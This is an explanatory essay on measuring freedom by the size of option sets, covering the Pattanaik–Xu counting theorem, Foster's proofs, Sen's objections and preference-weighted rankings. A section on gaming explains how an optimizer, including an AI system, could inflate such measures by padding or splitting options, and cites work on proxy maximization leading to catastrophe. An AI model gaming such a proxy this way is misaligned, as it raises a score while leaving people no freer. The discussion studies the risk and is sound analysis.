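# Measuring freedom by the size of an option set, and whether such measures can be gamed

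## What it means to measure freedom by the options a person has

Economists and philosophers have tried to measure a person's freedom by the set of options open to that person. For example, two patients might both need an operation. The first can have it only at the county hospital, while the second can have it there or at either of two other hospitals. Most people would say that the second patient has more freedom in the matter, without asking which hospital that patient picks. Researchers in this field try to turn that judgment into a general rule that also covers comparisons where the answer is far from obvious.

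### Option sets and freedom rankings

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, gives a workable definition. An *option set* is a collection of options such that the person will end up with exactly one of them. An *option* belongs in the set if the person can choose it, or if the situation forces it on the person. The second condition lets the definition cover people who have no choice at all. Someone who may decide about insurance faces the set {buy insurance, skip insurance}, while someone who has to buy it faces {buy insurance}. A set of that second kind, with one option in it, is a *singleton*. (Other writers call option sets "opportunity sets" or "menus".)

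A *freedom ranking* is a rule for deciding whether one option set offers at least as much freedom as another. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) initially requires only that every set offer at least as much freedom as itself, and that if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The rule may leave some pairs unranked.

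The most cautious ranking compares two sets only when one contains the other. That is enough to rank the two patients above, but not if the first can go only to the county hospital and the second only to the two others. Counting the options ranks the sets in that case and in every other. Foster criticizes the first rule for its "severe incompleteness" and the second for its "profound arbitrariness", and much of the later work is a search for a rule better than either.

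Researchers usually defend a ranking with *axioms*, conditions they think any acceptable ranking should meet. One example is monotonicity, the condition that adding an option to a set never leaves a person with less freedom. Foster remarks that few people would quarrel with it. The researcher then works out which rankings satisfy all the axioms. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting the options is the only ranking that satisfies three plausible axioms. Anyone who rejects counting must therefore reject at least one of the three axioms.

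### Why the outcome is not enough

Economists had a simpler approach, which was to value an option set by what the person chooses from it. In *Freedom of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1987) illustrates this with a consumer's budget set, which is all the bundles of goods the consumer can afford. Suppose every bundle disappears from the shops except the one the consumer was going to buy. The consumer still buys it and, on the standard view, is exactly as well off as before. Sen objects that people wrongly infer from this that the consumer has lost no freedom. How free someone is and how much that freedom contributes to their well-being are separate questions, and the standard view is at best an answer to the second.

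Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who has just chosen to become a teacher. An assessor could look at the salary, the benefits and the kind of life teachers lead, and conclude that Jill has done well. But Jill might have preferred civil engineering, and her society might have regarded most occupations, including engineering, as unsuitable for women and removed them before she chose. Or a village chieftain might have pressed his own preferences on her, or an official might have made the choice in her name. Foster holds that facts like these can change the assessment even if Jill would also have picked teaching if free to choose. She becomes a teacher in every case, so the outcome can't explain why the assessments differ.

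Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, makes the same point with a starker comparison between Gandhi on a hunger strike and a famine victim. Neither is eating, but only Gandhi could have eaten.

One reply is that the outcomes may in fact differ, since one man fasted and the other starved, and that an assessor who described outcomes fully enough would need nothing else. Sen himself worked out a version of this idea in the 1987 lecture. If x/S means choosing x from the set S, then shrinking S to a smaller set T changes the outcome from x/S to x/T, even if the person still picks x. Gustafsson answers that this notation only moves the information about unchosen options into the description of the chosen one. That seems right, and the choice between the two descriptions makes no difference to measuring freedom, because someone still has to say how much more S offers than T.

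Unchosen options can also alter what people do. In Sen's example, someone who normally prefers *The Times* to every other newspaper may refuse to read it once the government has banned the others.

### Opportunity and process

Jill's story mixes two aspects of freedom that Sen separates. The *opportunity aspect* concerns what a person is able to have, do or be. The *process aspect* concerns how the result comes about, in particular whether someone else imposes it.

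Sen gives the example of Natasha, who has thought it over and wants to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay in, she loses in the process aspect of freedom, because others have decided for her, and in the opportunity aspect, because she cannot do what she wanted. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but the order still violates the process aspect. Being forced to stay at home and polish other people's shoes would be worse than being forced to go out, mainly because of the opportunity aspect, since the coercion is the same in both cases.

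Option sets capture the opportunity aspect of freedom but very little of the process aspect. Natasha's option set is the singleton {stay in} whether the authorities lock the door or a flood closes the road, so we cannot tell from the set which happened. Sen gives a more serious case. With equal medical care, women tend to live longer than men, so a planner who cared only about equal opportunity to live long could argue for treating men's illnesses more thoroughly than women's. Comparing option sets would not bring out the objection that this plan treats women unfairly. A person can therefore score high on any measure of this family while facing a good deal of coercion.

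To isolate the opportunity aspect of freedom, Foster supposes that Jill chooses freely from a set of careers that nobody has tampered with, and that she becomes a civil engineer, her favorite career. In one version, civil engineering is the only career open to her, while in the other she picks it from a wide range of attractive careers. If she has more freedom in the second version, the extra freedom must come from the careers she turned down.

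A measure also depends on what goes into the set. Sen argued for counting capabilities, meaning what people can actually do or be, rather than the goods and incomes that serve as means. Two people may own identical bicycles, but a disability may prevent one of them from riding. Measuring capabilities also lets us include hardships for which nobody in particular is to blame. If low wages leave a worker hungry, being well fed is missing from the worker's option set, even if no one has stopped the worker from seeking a better job.

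### Why unchosen options might matter

Options that a person turns down could matter for two reasons. Freedom has *instrumental* value if it leads to other good things, and *intrinsic* value if it is good for its own sake. The instrumental case is easy to make, because a larger set gives a person a better chance of finding something good and protects people who do not yet know what they will want. If Jill might come to prefer either teaching or engineering, she has reason to want both kept open.

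To test whether freedom of choice has intrinsic value, Gustafsson considers someone who will buy insurance whatever happens, and asks whether it is better for this person to face {buy insurance, skip insurance} than {buy insurance}. If freedom of choice has intrinsic value and the larger set offers it, the larger set should be better, other things being equal. If its value is purely instrumental, the option of skipping doesn't benefit this buyer. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value, although many liberals think it does. People with similar politics disagree about this. Sen points out that Milton Friedman defended economic freedom chiefly for what it produces, while James Buchanan, another defender of markets, argued that democratic procedures have no general defense based on their results. Sen finds the same split among socialists, with Oskar Lange and Abba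 Lerner on the instrumental side and Marx on the other.

The answer affects how one should treat options that nobody would take, and two kinds of these need separate names. A *dominated option* is one that any rational person would rank below some other option in the same set. Sen's example, which Gustafsson takes up, is a second car much like the first except for a defective gearbox. Sen thinks a person could reasonably deny that this car expands their opportunities, even if it is quite a good car. Gustafsson grants that it may add freedom "in some trivial sense" but denies that it adds any freedom of intrinsic value. A *worthless option* is one that the person has no reason to want, whatever else is available. If the good car were unavailable, the one with the bad gearbox would be well worth having, but a car with no engine would still be worthless to a buyer who only wants to drive.

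### How an optimizer could game a measure

Foster notes that a larger set gives a person more opportunity only if the added options have positive value and the extra effort of deciding does not cancel the gain. The first condition often holds when nobody is trying to raise the count. Hospitals are expensive and the people who build them expect patients, so the number of hospitals within a patient's reach is a reasonable guide to the patient's freedom. But if a health authority paid its managers by the number of hospitals on each patient's list, they would have a reason to add names to the list, which is much faster than building hospitals. An *optimizer* is any person, firm or AI system that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure, and the worry is that it will find ways to raise the score that leave people no freer.

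This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's catchier version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* objects that this cannot be right as it stands, since Goodhart advised on the New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms, two of which fit the hospital list. The manager can change the measure directly without affecting the goal, as a teacher can by changing grades. The manager can also push the measure to extreme values, where its old relationship to the goal may no longer hold. What was true of lists of three hospitals need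 not be true of lists of sixty. How much damage follows depends on the measure and on the optimizer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that maximizing a proxy correlated with a goal need not maximize the goal, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful under pressure. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, while a sufficiently constrained agent can still improve on the status quo.

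*Padding* means raising a measure of freedom by adding worthless options or near-duplicates. A manager adds a worthless option, for example, by listing a hospital that has no surgeon. A *near-duplicate* differs from an option already in the set only in ways that do not matter to the choice, such as canned tomatoes from the same factory sold at the same price under another label. Either kind of padding may only make the score uninformative, but it does further harm when it uses up money or attention that would have gone to real options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a similar line between a weak regime, in which further optimization of a proxy is useless, and a strong one, in which it makes things worse.

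*Splitting* means raising a count by describing one option as several. The county hospital has a north entrance and a south entrance, so the manager lists it twice. Unlike padding, splitting adds no new option. It is also hard to rule out, because options do not come already divided into a list. A blog post, Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Liberty, Libertarianism* (2013), compares a London full of traffic lights with an Albania that has few lights but restricts civil and religious liberties. In its invented figures, red lights stop people 18,623,545 times in a year and denial of the vote does so 42,658 times. The traffic lights are the greater threat to freedom if we count single acts, but if we count kinds of act, stopping at a light is one restriction among others.

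Gustafsson's insurance case shows the same looseness. A person may face {get insurance, skip insurance} and {buy insurance, get free insurance, skip insurance} at the same time. Gustafsson suggests judging the situation by whichever set offers the more valuable freedom of choice. This causes no problem for Gustafsson, who doesn't measure freedom by counting options. But combined with a plain count, the rule would increase measured freedom every time an option was split, because the finest description always has the most options.

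These questions matter in practice because researchers have proposed AI systems whose objective is to keep or widen people's options. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language-model assistants to bring users quickly to states "where they have many choices", without trying to infer what the users want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that assigns power log₂ k to a person who can choose among k different goals, each certain to succeed. The person's measured power therefore depends heavily on which goals count as different.

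## Counting options: every option adds the same freedom

The *cardinality rule* measures freedom by counting options, so every option adds the same amount. Pattanaik and Xu derived it from three axioms, none of which involves counting. Two concern sets with only one or two options, and the third concerns adding or removing a single option, but together they determine the ranking of sets of any size.

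### The three axioms

Let X be the finite collection of all the options under discussion, and let A and B be option sets drawn from it. A R B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A P B means that A offers strictly more, and A I B means that they offer the same. |A| is the number of options in A, and A ∪ {x} is the set A with option x added. As before, R is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The axioms are:

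- *Indifference between no-choice situations* (the no-choice axiom, for short). All singletons offer the same freedom. For any options x and y, {x} I {y}.
- *Strict monotonicity*. Two options offer strictly more freedom than either of them alone. For any two different options x and y, {x, y} P {x}.
- *Independence*. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option that they share, leaves their ranking as it was. If x is in neither A nor B, then A R B if and only if A ∪ {x} R B ∪ {x}.

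*Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse* (Gekker and Piggins, 2009) compares a menu that offers only steak with one that offers monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. A diner who likes steak best may well prefer the steak menu, even though it leaves nothing to choose. By the three axioms, the other menu offers more freedom whatever the diner likes.

### Why only counting satisfies them

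Counting satisfies the axioms because all singletons have one option, two is more than one, and adding an option to each of two sets doesn't change the difference in their sizes. It is harder to show that no other ranking satisfies them. Foster gives a short proof in four steps.

1. *Independence extends to groups of options.* To add five new options to both A and B, add them one at a time. The ranking survives each addition, so it survives all five. The same goes for removing them.
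2. *A set offers strictly more freedom than any smaller set inside it.* Suppose A is B plus one further option a. Pick any option b in B. By strict monotonicity, {a, b} P {b}. Now add the rest of B to both sides. The left side becomes A and the right side becomes B, so A P B. If A has several further options, add them one by one and use transitivity.
3. *Sets of the same size offer the same freedom.* For singletons this is the no-choice axiom. Suppose it holds for all sets with fewer than k options, and let A and B have k options each. If A and B share an option, remove it from both. What remains has k − 1 options on each side, so the two sides are equal, and they stay equal when we put the shared option back. If A and B share nothing, take an option a out of A and an option b out of B, which leaves A′ and B′. These are equal because each has k − 1 options. Adding a to both gives A I B′ ∪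 {a}. Since {a} I {b}, adding all of B′ to both of those gives B′ ∪ {a} I B. Hence A I B.
4. *Size therefore decides every comparison.* If A has at least as many options as B, pick a set C inside A with exactly |B| options. Then A R C by step 2 (or because A and C are the same set), and C I B by step 3, so A R B. If A has fewer options than B, enlarge A to a set C with |B| options. Then C P A and C I B, so B P A.

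To illustrate the proof, suppose X contains only the hospitals county (c), east (e) and west (w). A patient can face seven option sets: three singletons, three pairs and the full list.

The singletons are equal by the no-choice axiom. Strict monotonicity gives {e, w} P {e}, and {e} I {c}, so {e, w} P {c}. This settles the case of the two patients with no hospital in common. Adding w to both sides of {c} I {e} gives {c, w} I {e, w}, and adding e to both sides of {c} I {w} gives {c, e} I {e, w}, so all three pairs are equal. Adding w to both sides of {c, e} P {c} gives {c, e, w} P {c, w}, so the full list offers more freedom than that pair, and therefore more than any pair. The seven sets thus rank in three levels, by size.

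Suppose someone claims that {c, e} offers more freedom than {c, w} because the west hospital is filthy. We can remove c from both sets by independence, so {e} must offer more freedom than {w}. This contradicts the no-choice axiom, so anyone who makes the claim must give up one of the two axioms.

### Which axiom does the work

Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one is responsible for the result. Strict monotonicity guarantees that a second option adds freedom, however bad the option is. Foster replaced it with the milder condition that a second option never reduces freedom. This allows only one more ranking, the *trivial ranking*, on which all option sets offer the same freedom. To see why, take any two options x and y. If {x, y} offers more freedom than {y}, then every pair offers more freedom than every singleton, and the original proof still works. If the two sets offer equal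 freedom, independence extends the tie to sets of every size. Strict monotonicity is therefore needed only to exclude the trivial ranking, which nobody wants.

Monotonicity settles the direction of the count. If we assumed only that pairs and singletons were comparable, a ranking on which fewer options mean more freedom would also satisfy the other axioms. That ranking makes some sense if someone else does the choosing. Foster imagines a mortal enemy who picks from the person's menu, so that a longer menu can only hurt. Gekker and Piggins imagine a diner who has never eaten monkfish and will receive a dish at random, with unknown probabilities. A diner who dislikes uncertainty would rather have the monkfish off the menu. From axioms suited to an extreme version of this dislike, Gekker and Piggins prove that the diner must prefer menus with fewer unfamiliar dishes. They grant that monotonicity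 is reasonable for ranking menus by how much choice they offer, but they object to using it to judge how good a menu is for the diner.

Foster accepts the half of independence that says adding the same option to two ranked sets shouldn't reverse their order, but doubts the half that says removing a shared option must preserve it. Suppose A offers more freedom than B, but a third set C is so rich that neither A nor B adds any freedom to it. Then A and C together offer the same freedom as B and C together. If removing shared options preserved the ranking, A and B would also offer the same freedom, which contradicts the assumption that A offers more.

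Foster proves that if we keep the milder monotonicity condition and drop the removal half of independence, the only rankings left are *capped counts*. A count capped at k ranks sets by their number of options, except that all sets with k or more options are equal. A cap of 1 gives the trivial ranking, since every set has at least one option. A cap of n, where n is the number of options in X, gives the full count. With our three hospitals and a cap of 2, a second hospital adds freedom but a third does not.

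The no-choice axiom and the safe half of independence still make all sets of the same size equal, so the remaining measures can differ only in the sizes at which another option adds freedom. If going from three options to four adds nothing, then adding one more option to both sides shows that going from four to five adds nothing either, and the same reasoning applies at every larger size.

The table gives the rankings that survive each combination of axioms. Every cell assumes the no-choice axiom.

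| | A second option never reduces freedom | A second option always adds freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a shared option never reverses the ranking | Count capped at any k from 1 to n | Count capped at any k from 2 to n |
| Adding or removing a shared option preserves the ranking | Trivial ranking or full count | Full count |

Foster concludes that the theorem depends mainly on the no-choice axiom. Even if we weaken the other axioms, none of the rankings in the table distinguishes good options from bad ones. Capping the count at k has some appeal, because a patient with sixty hospitals within reach gains little from another, and padding the set beyond k options doesn't raise the score. But the axioms don't determine k, and below the cap a hospital without a surgeon raises the score as much as a good one.

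Foster also rewrites the count as a sum, with a 1 for every option in the set and a 0 for every option outside it. The no-choice axiom makes all the contributions equal. Foster asks whether, without that axiom, each option might contribute its own weight.

### Why Pattanaik and Xu called counting naive

Pattanaik and Xu recognized the problem themselves, calling their axioms "plausible" but the resulting principle "naive" in their paper's summary. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, recall an example from the 1990 paper in which a traveler who can already use a blue car also gets the use of a red one. Under the cardinality rule, the red car increases the traveler's freedom by as much as a train would. This follows from the axioms because {blue car} I {train}, and adding the red car to both sets makes {blue car, red car} equal to {train, red car}. Sen raises a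 different objection, that both the no-choice axiom and monotonicity ignore how good the options are for the person choosing.

One can therefore take the theorem as an argument for counting or as a warning that one of the axioms is wrong. Foster suggests that it applies to the narrower question of how to measure freedom when we know almost nothing about the options. If we can't tell the options apart, we can do little except count them, and objecting that the count omits quality doesn't help. But when we know the person's preferences, defenders of the no-choice axiom have to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

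### The case for leaving preferences out

Some philosophers accept that challenge. Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, interviewed one of them, Ian Carter of the University of Pavia. Carter argues that when liberals call for equal freedom, the most extensive freedom, or enough freedom for everyone, their demands make sense only if a person can have more or less freedom overall. The freedom to read a particular newspaper may be valuable because the paper is worth reading. But if freedom is also valuable as such, the value of all a person's freedoms must depend partly on how much freedom they contain. Carter calls this *non-specific* value, and concludes that we have to measure the amount of freedom without considering how valuable each option is.

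Grading the options by value before counting them would defeat the purpose. If a set scores higher for having better options, we could stop talking about freedom and simply talk about good options. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka noticed this and concluded that the idea of overall freedom was redundant. Carter replies that they had considered only graded measures, which can be useful but measure how much freedom contributes to other values. Matthew Kramer has proposed a compromise that multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by factors for their value. Carter rejects this too, because the multipliers still depend on what the particular options are worth.

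Hillel Steiner reaches a similar position from a theory of justice. Carter describes it as Kantian, since it treats freedom as an external relation between persons and their preferences as "neither here nor there". A state that follows this view can ask what each citizen is prevented from doing without deciding whether worship is worth more than football. Carter adds that liberals want freedom to be an independent standard. If they defend private property because it is good for freedom, they can't also define freedom as the absence of violations of private property. A government risks the same circularity if it counts only the options it approves of and then cites the score to show that its policies make people free.

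This is a good argument for an ungraded measure if freedom has non-specific value, but anyone who agrees with Gustafsson that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value will reject the premise. The argument also isn't enough to establish the cardinality rule. Carter told Costella that he doesn't exactly favor simple counting, and that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. The no-choice axiom, for example, is close to a truism about choice, since a singleton leaves nothing to choose, but it is less obvious as a claim about freedom. A prisoner who can only sit in a cell and a pilgrim who can only walk a fixed road both have no choice, but one could reasonably hold that the pilgrim is freer.

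Carter and Steiner also disagree about whether a group's total freedom can change. Steiner thinks it is constant, so one member's gain is always another's loss. Carter thinks it can rise or fall with property rules, scarcity and people's willingness to cooperate. If Steiner is right, an optimizer told to maximize total freedom can only redistribute it, and any rise in the total score must be a measurement error.

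### Whether a count already assumes an evaluation

The economist Robert Sugden agrees with Carter that freedom has something like non-specific value, and that we should therefore measure it neutrally. But Sugden argues that quantities of action can't be measured neutrally, because any metric reflects some view about what matters. If he is right, freedom is valuable as such, but we can't find out how much of it we have.

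Carter's reply in the interview with Costella depends on separating three properties that a measure might have:

- It is *value-free* if its definition contains no ethical terms.
- It is *value-neutral* to the extent that it does not favor any of a given range of ethical positions over the others.
- It is *value-independent* if we can justify the definition without any ethical reasons at all.

Carter thinks Sugden showed at most that no measure is value-independent. The argument from non-specific value requires only that the measure be value-free. Similarly, a doctor may count calories to help a patient stay healthy, although the definition of a calorie contains no medical terms.

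The reply seems to me to answer the charge that options can't be counted without grading them, but it leaves much room for dispute about what to count. Counting hospitals is value-free, and so is counting hospital entrances. Choosing between the two counts requires a further reason, and which of two patients ranks as freer may depend on that choice.

### Whether driving to town is one option or a thousand

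To count options, we have to decide where one ends and another begins, which philosophers call the problem of *individuation*. Driving to town can be one option, or a thousand if the driver may leave at any minute, take any of several roads and wear any shirt. The three axioms don't settle how to divide options, because the proof starts with a collection X already divided into options and works for every division. Two assessors can therefore accept the theorem and still disagree about who is freer, and the theorem doesn't prevent either from splitting one option into many to raise the count.

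The difficulty affects ordinary comparisons too. Steiner (1983), in *How Free*, asks whether we are certain that a dirt farmer in the Appalachians has more personal liberty than an inmate of a well-appointed modern prison. The inmate may have more options if we count activities, since the prison has a gym, a library and classes, but the farmer has far more if we count places to go. Carter (1992), in *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom*, argues that trying to measure freedom is useful partly because definitions of freedom often rest on such intuitive judgments, so working out the measurements shows how far the definitions really conflict.

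Carter answers the individuation problem by looking at the physical dimensions of action. He measures how much movement through space and time is open to a person, so describing the same movement in a second way adds nothing. This also makes the size of the unit less important. Suppose one person can go anywhere within two square kilometers and another anywhere within one. They score 200 and 100 if we divide the land into hectares, and 800 and 400 if we use quarter hectares, so the ratio is the same.

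The drawback is that physical extent is a poor guide to importance. A red light stops a ton of metal and a ban on voting only stops a hand from marking a piece of paper, yet the ban is the more serious restriction. Carter's measure partly answers this objection because it counts "expected sets of conjunctively unprevented options", meaning combinations of actions that a person could perform together, weighted by the probability that nobody would prevent them. Suppose a citizen can worship or not in the morning and then has ten independent yes-or-no choices. That makes 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 possible days. If the police jail anyone who worships, and jail leaves no further choices, only 1,025 remain: the 1,024 days without worship, and one day of worship followed by jail. A red light only delays the driver by a minute and leaves the rest of the day's choices open.

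But trivial choices multiply in the same way. If the persecuted citizen gets two more yes-or-no choices, such as whether to wear a hat and whether to whistle, there are 4,097 possible days, twice as many as the free citizen has. Weighting the choices by physical extent would make the hat count for less, but it would do the same to the ballot paper. Carter admits that the metric may not match common-sense comparisons and may need revision. The argument for some value-free measure would still hold, but nobody could use the metric until it was revised.

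### Volume when there are infinitely many options

If we keep shrinking the units, counting them turns into measuring volume. Economists need a measure like volume anyway, because many option sets are infinite. A consumer who can buy any fraction of a kilogram can afford infinitely many bundles of goods, and so can a richer consumer, which means we can't distinguish their freedom by counting options.

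*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes Xu's 2004 solution, which ranks budget sets by volume. With two goods, the volume is an area. With $100 and prices of $10 and $5, a person can buy at most 10 units of one good or 20 of the other, so the affordable bundles form a triangle with an area of 100. Doubling the income gives a triangle with an area of 400. Measuring one good in pounds instead of kilograms multiplies every area by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't depend on the units.

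The same idea works for other options if we can place them on scales where more is always better, such as health and mobility. We then measure the region the options dominate, meaning every point that some option matches or beats on every scale. In one of Fayard and colleagues' examples, a set with the single option (10, 3) has an area of 30. A second set, with options (2, 10) and (5, 5), has an area of 35. A third has eight options, running from (1, 8) and (2, 7) down to (8, 1), and an area of 36. Counting options gives the third set four times the freedom of the second, although its area is only slightly larger.

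Volume is also harder to inflate by adding poor options. Adding a thousand options that are worse than (10, 3) on both scales leaves the area at 30. But this works only because we decide in advance what counts as better, which is the sort of judgment Carter wanted to keep out of the measure. Fayard and colleagues point out other weaknesses. Swapping the two scales leaves the volume unchanged, even for someone who cares far more about health than about mobility. This is the same indifference as in the no-choice axiom, applied to scales. Some real additions also don't increase the volume. Adding (2, 0) to the set {(1, 1)} gives the person access to a higher level of one good, but it extends the region only by a line, which has no area. Fayard and colleagues propose weighting each point in the region by a function of its value before adding the points up. If that function is constant, their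 measure is a multiple of the volume.

### The count in current research

The cardinality rule is still in use. Basteck and Lojkine apply it to *mechanisms*, which are rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as a voting system or a procedure for assigning flats. They consider only strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misreporting. A person's option set contains every outcome that person could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's stays fixed. The *cardinal index of freedom* is the number of outcomes in this set that differ for that person. If two assignments give Ann the same flat and differ only for her neighbors, they count once.

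Suppose three people take turns choosing one of three flats. The first person has an index of 3, the second 2, and the last 1. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter has an index of 2 if their vote decides the result and 1 otherwise, so the expected index is 1 plus the probability of being decisive. With three voters and majority rule, if the other two vote by independent coin flips, they split half the time, so the expected index is 1.5. Basteck and Lojkine point out that the standard measures of voting power are also probabilities of being decisive, under different assumptions about how the others vote.

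Merging outcomes that are the same for Ann partly solves the problem of the red and blue cars. But two outcomes merge only if she would be indifferent between them under every preference the model allows. If the model allows people to care about color, the cars still count as two options.

Basteck and Lojkine also give a reason to count options that has nothing to do with freedom as such. They prove that if a person is equally likely to have any strict ranking of the flats, a higher index makes the person at least as likely to get one of their top m flats, for every m. The chance of getting the favorite is the index divided by the number of flats, so it is 1 for the first person to choose, 2/3 for the next and 1/3 for the last. Foster similarly notes that a method of Kenneth Arrow's, which averages over the preferences a person might turn out to have, can reduce to plain counting when every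 preference ordering is equally likely. But the assumption behind both results is strong, since it makes a flat with no roof as likely as any other to be someone's favorite.

Basteck and Lojkine also compare mechanisms without counting options or using probabilities. They prove that one strategy-proof mechanism serves a person at least as well as another in every case if and only if the person's option set under the first always contains their option set under the second. They assume that each outcome would be the person's sole favorite under some preference the model allows. To show why they need this assumption, they describe someone who always ranks c below a and b. Letting this person choose between a and b is always better for them than imposing c, even though {a, b} does not contain {c}. The assumption rules out worthless options, so we can't use the theorem to decide whether adding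 one would make anybody freer.

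## Weighting options by what the chooser prefers

Counting ranks a filthy hospital equal to a good one when each is the only option, because the no-choice axiom treats all single-option sets as equal. Sen objected in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), a reply to Pattanaik and Xu published in the same special issue as their theorem. In 1991 he proposed a ranking that takes preferences into account.

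### Excellent options and dreadful ones

Foster builds an example on Sen's 1990 work. Three options are great, terrific and wonderful, and three others are bad, awful and dismal. Everyone prefers any of the excellent options to any of the dreadful ones, whatever else they disagree about. By the cardinality rule, a choice among the three dreadful options gives a person exactly as much freedom as a choice among the three excellent ones. That is hard to accept if freedom is supposed to be an opportunity to live in a way one has reason to value.

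Sen's other objection concerns people who have only one option. As Puppe (1995) reports in *Freedom of choice and rational decisions*, Sen suggested that if a person strictly prefers x to y, then {x} offers that person more freedom than {y}. A patient who has to use an excellent hospital would then be freer than a patient who has to use a filthy one. His general reason was that nobody can affirm the importance of freedom without also assigning "fundamental importance to preference".

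Van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* gives the usual argument for the no-choice axiom: someone with only one option has no real choice. On this view, the patient at the excellent hospital is luckier than the other patient but has no more freedom.

But combined with the half of independence that Foster considers safe, the axiom implies that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Anyone who wants the three excellent options to rank higher therefore has good reason to reject it.

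### The indirect utility rule

The simplest way to account for preferences is to value an option set by its best option. Suppose the person can rank all the options in X from best to worst, with ties allowed. Under the *indirect utility rule*, A offers at least as much freedom as B if A contains an option that the person likes at least as well as everything in B. The name comes from consumer theory, where an indirect utility function gives the highest utility a consumer can reach with a given budget. The rule ranks freedom using the same standard view that Sen criticized with the example of the emptied shops.

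Foster proves that this is the only ranking that satisfies four axioms. Two of them are familiar: a second option never reduces freedom, and adding the same option to two sets never reverses their ranking. The other two are new:

- *Extension*. Singletons rank as the person's preferences do. {a} R {b} if and only if the person likes a at least as well as b.
- *Composition*. If {a} offers at least as much freedom as B, and at least as much as {d}, then {a} offers at least as much as B ∪ {d}.

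Extension replaces the no-choice axiom and makes Sen's claim about singletons part of the ranking. To illustrate the proof, suppose a patient prefers the county hospital (c) to the east hospital (e), and the east to the west (w). By extension, {c} R {e} and {c} R {w}, so by composition {c} R {e, w}. Since {c} also offers at least as much freedom as itself, composition gives {c} R {c, e, w}. Adding options never reduces freedom, so {c, e, w} R {c} as well, and the two sets tie. The axiom about shared options is needed only to extend monotonicity from pairs to larger sets. The same reasoning shows that every set ties with the singleton containing its best option, and extension then ranks those singletons.

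The argument depends mostly on composition. The county hospital is at least as good as the east and at least as good as the west, so composition implies that having only the county hospital is at least as good as having both of the others. But a patient with only the county hospital has no choice to make, while a patient with the other two does. Sen and the standard view disagree about whether that matters. The cardinality rule violates composition, since {c} ties with {e} and with {w} but loses to {e, w}.

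Foster also derives the rule without composition, using an axiom called *consistency*: if A R B and C R D, then A ∪ C R B ∪ D. When A and C are both {c}, B is {e} and D is {w}, the axiom implies {c} R {e, w} from {c} R {e} and {c} R {w}. A person who thinks that choice matters for its own sake should therefore reject consistency too, although it looks less objectionable than composition.

The drawback of the rule is that it counts only the best option. Under it, Jill is no freer with a wide range of careers than with civil engineering alone, if engineering is her favorite. A traveler who likes all destinations equally loses no freedom when all but one become unreachable. And for someone determined not to eat, like Gandhi on hunger strike, the rule gives the same score whether the larder is full or empty.

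In return, nobody can raise the score by adding dominated options. Foster also says critics of the rule have to explain how unchosen options benefit a person whose preferences are fixed and known. Until someone does, Foster thinks, attempts to give those options credit will look ad hoc.

### Combining the best option with the number of options

Economists have nevertheless tried to combine the two measures. Foster scores each option by counting the options in X that it matches or beats, including itself. For our patient, the county hospital scores 3, the east 2 and the west 1. The quality of a set is the score of its best option.

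Foster describes three rankings that Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu built from quality and number. Two are *lexicographic*, meaning that they compare option sets by one of these criteria and use the other only to break ties.

- The *utility-first rule* compares the quality of the two sets and uses the number of options only to break ties.
- The *cardinality-first rule* compares the number of options and uses quality only to break ties.
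- The *dominance ranking* puts A at least as high as B only if A is at least as high in both quality and number. Otherwise it leaves them unranked, unless B is at least as high as A in both.

If the two patients with no hospital in common both have the preferences just described, the patient with {c} has quality 3 and one option, while the patient with {e, w} has quality 2 and two options. The first is freer under the utility-first rule, the second is freer under the cardinality-first rule, and the dominance ranking doesn't compare them. Foster finds that dominance leaves only about 10% of comparisons undecided when there are five options and no ties in preference.

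None of these rankings is a satisfactory compromise. The cardinality-first rule ranks three dismal options above two wonderful ones. The utility-first rule ranks one hospital above any number of slightly worse ones. All three rank a set higher whenever it gains an option, however bad, so adding a hospital without surgeons raises a set's ranking, just as it does under a simple count.

A less rigid approach is to average quality and number, but Foster shows that this can reverse a ranking when both sets gain the same option:

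| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best option | 7 | 5 |
| Number of options | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 4.5 |
| Quality after both sets gain an option of quality 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Number after the addition | 4 | 5 |
| Average after the addition | 6 | 6.5 |

Set A starts ahead because its best option is better than B's. When both sets gain the same new option, which is better still, their best options become equal, and B moves ahead because it has more options. It is odd that giving two people the same excellent opportunity should change which of them is freer.

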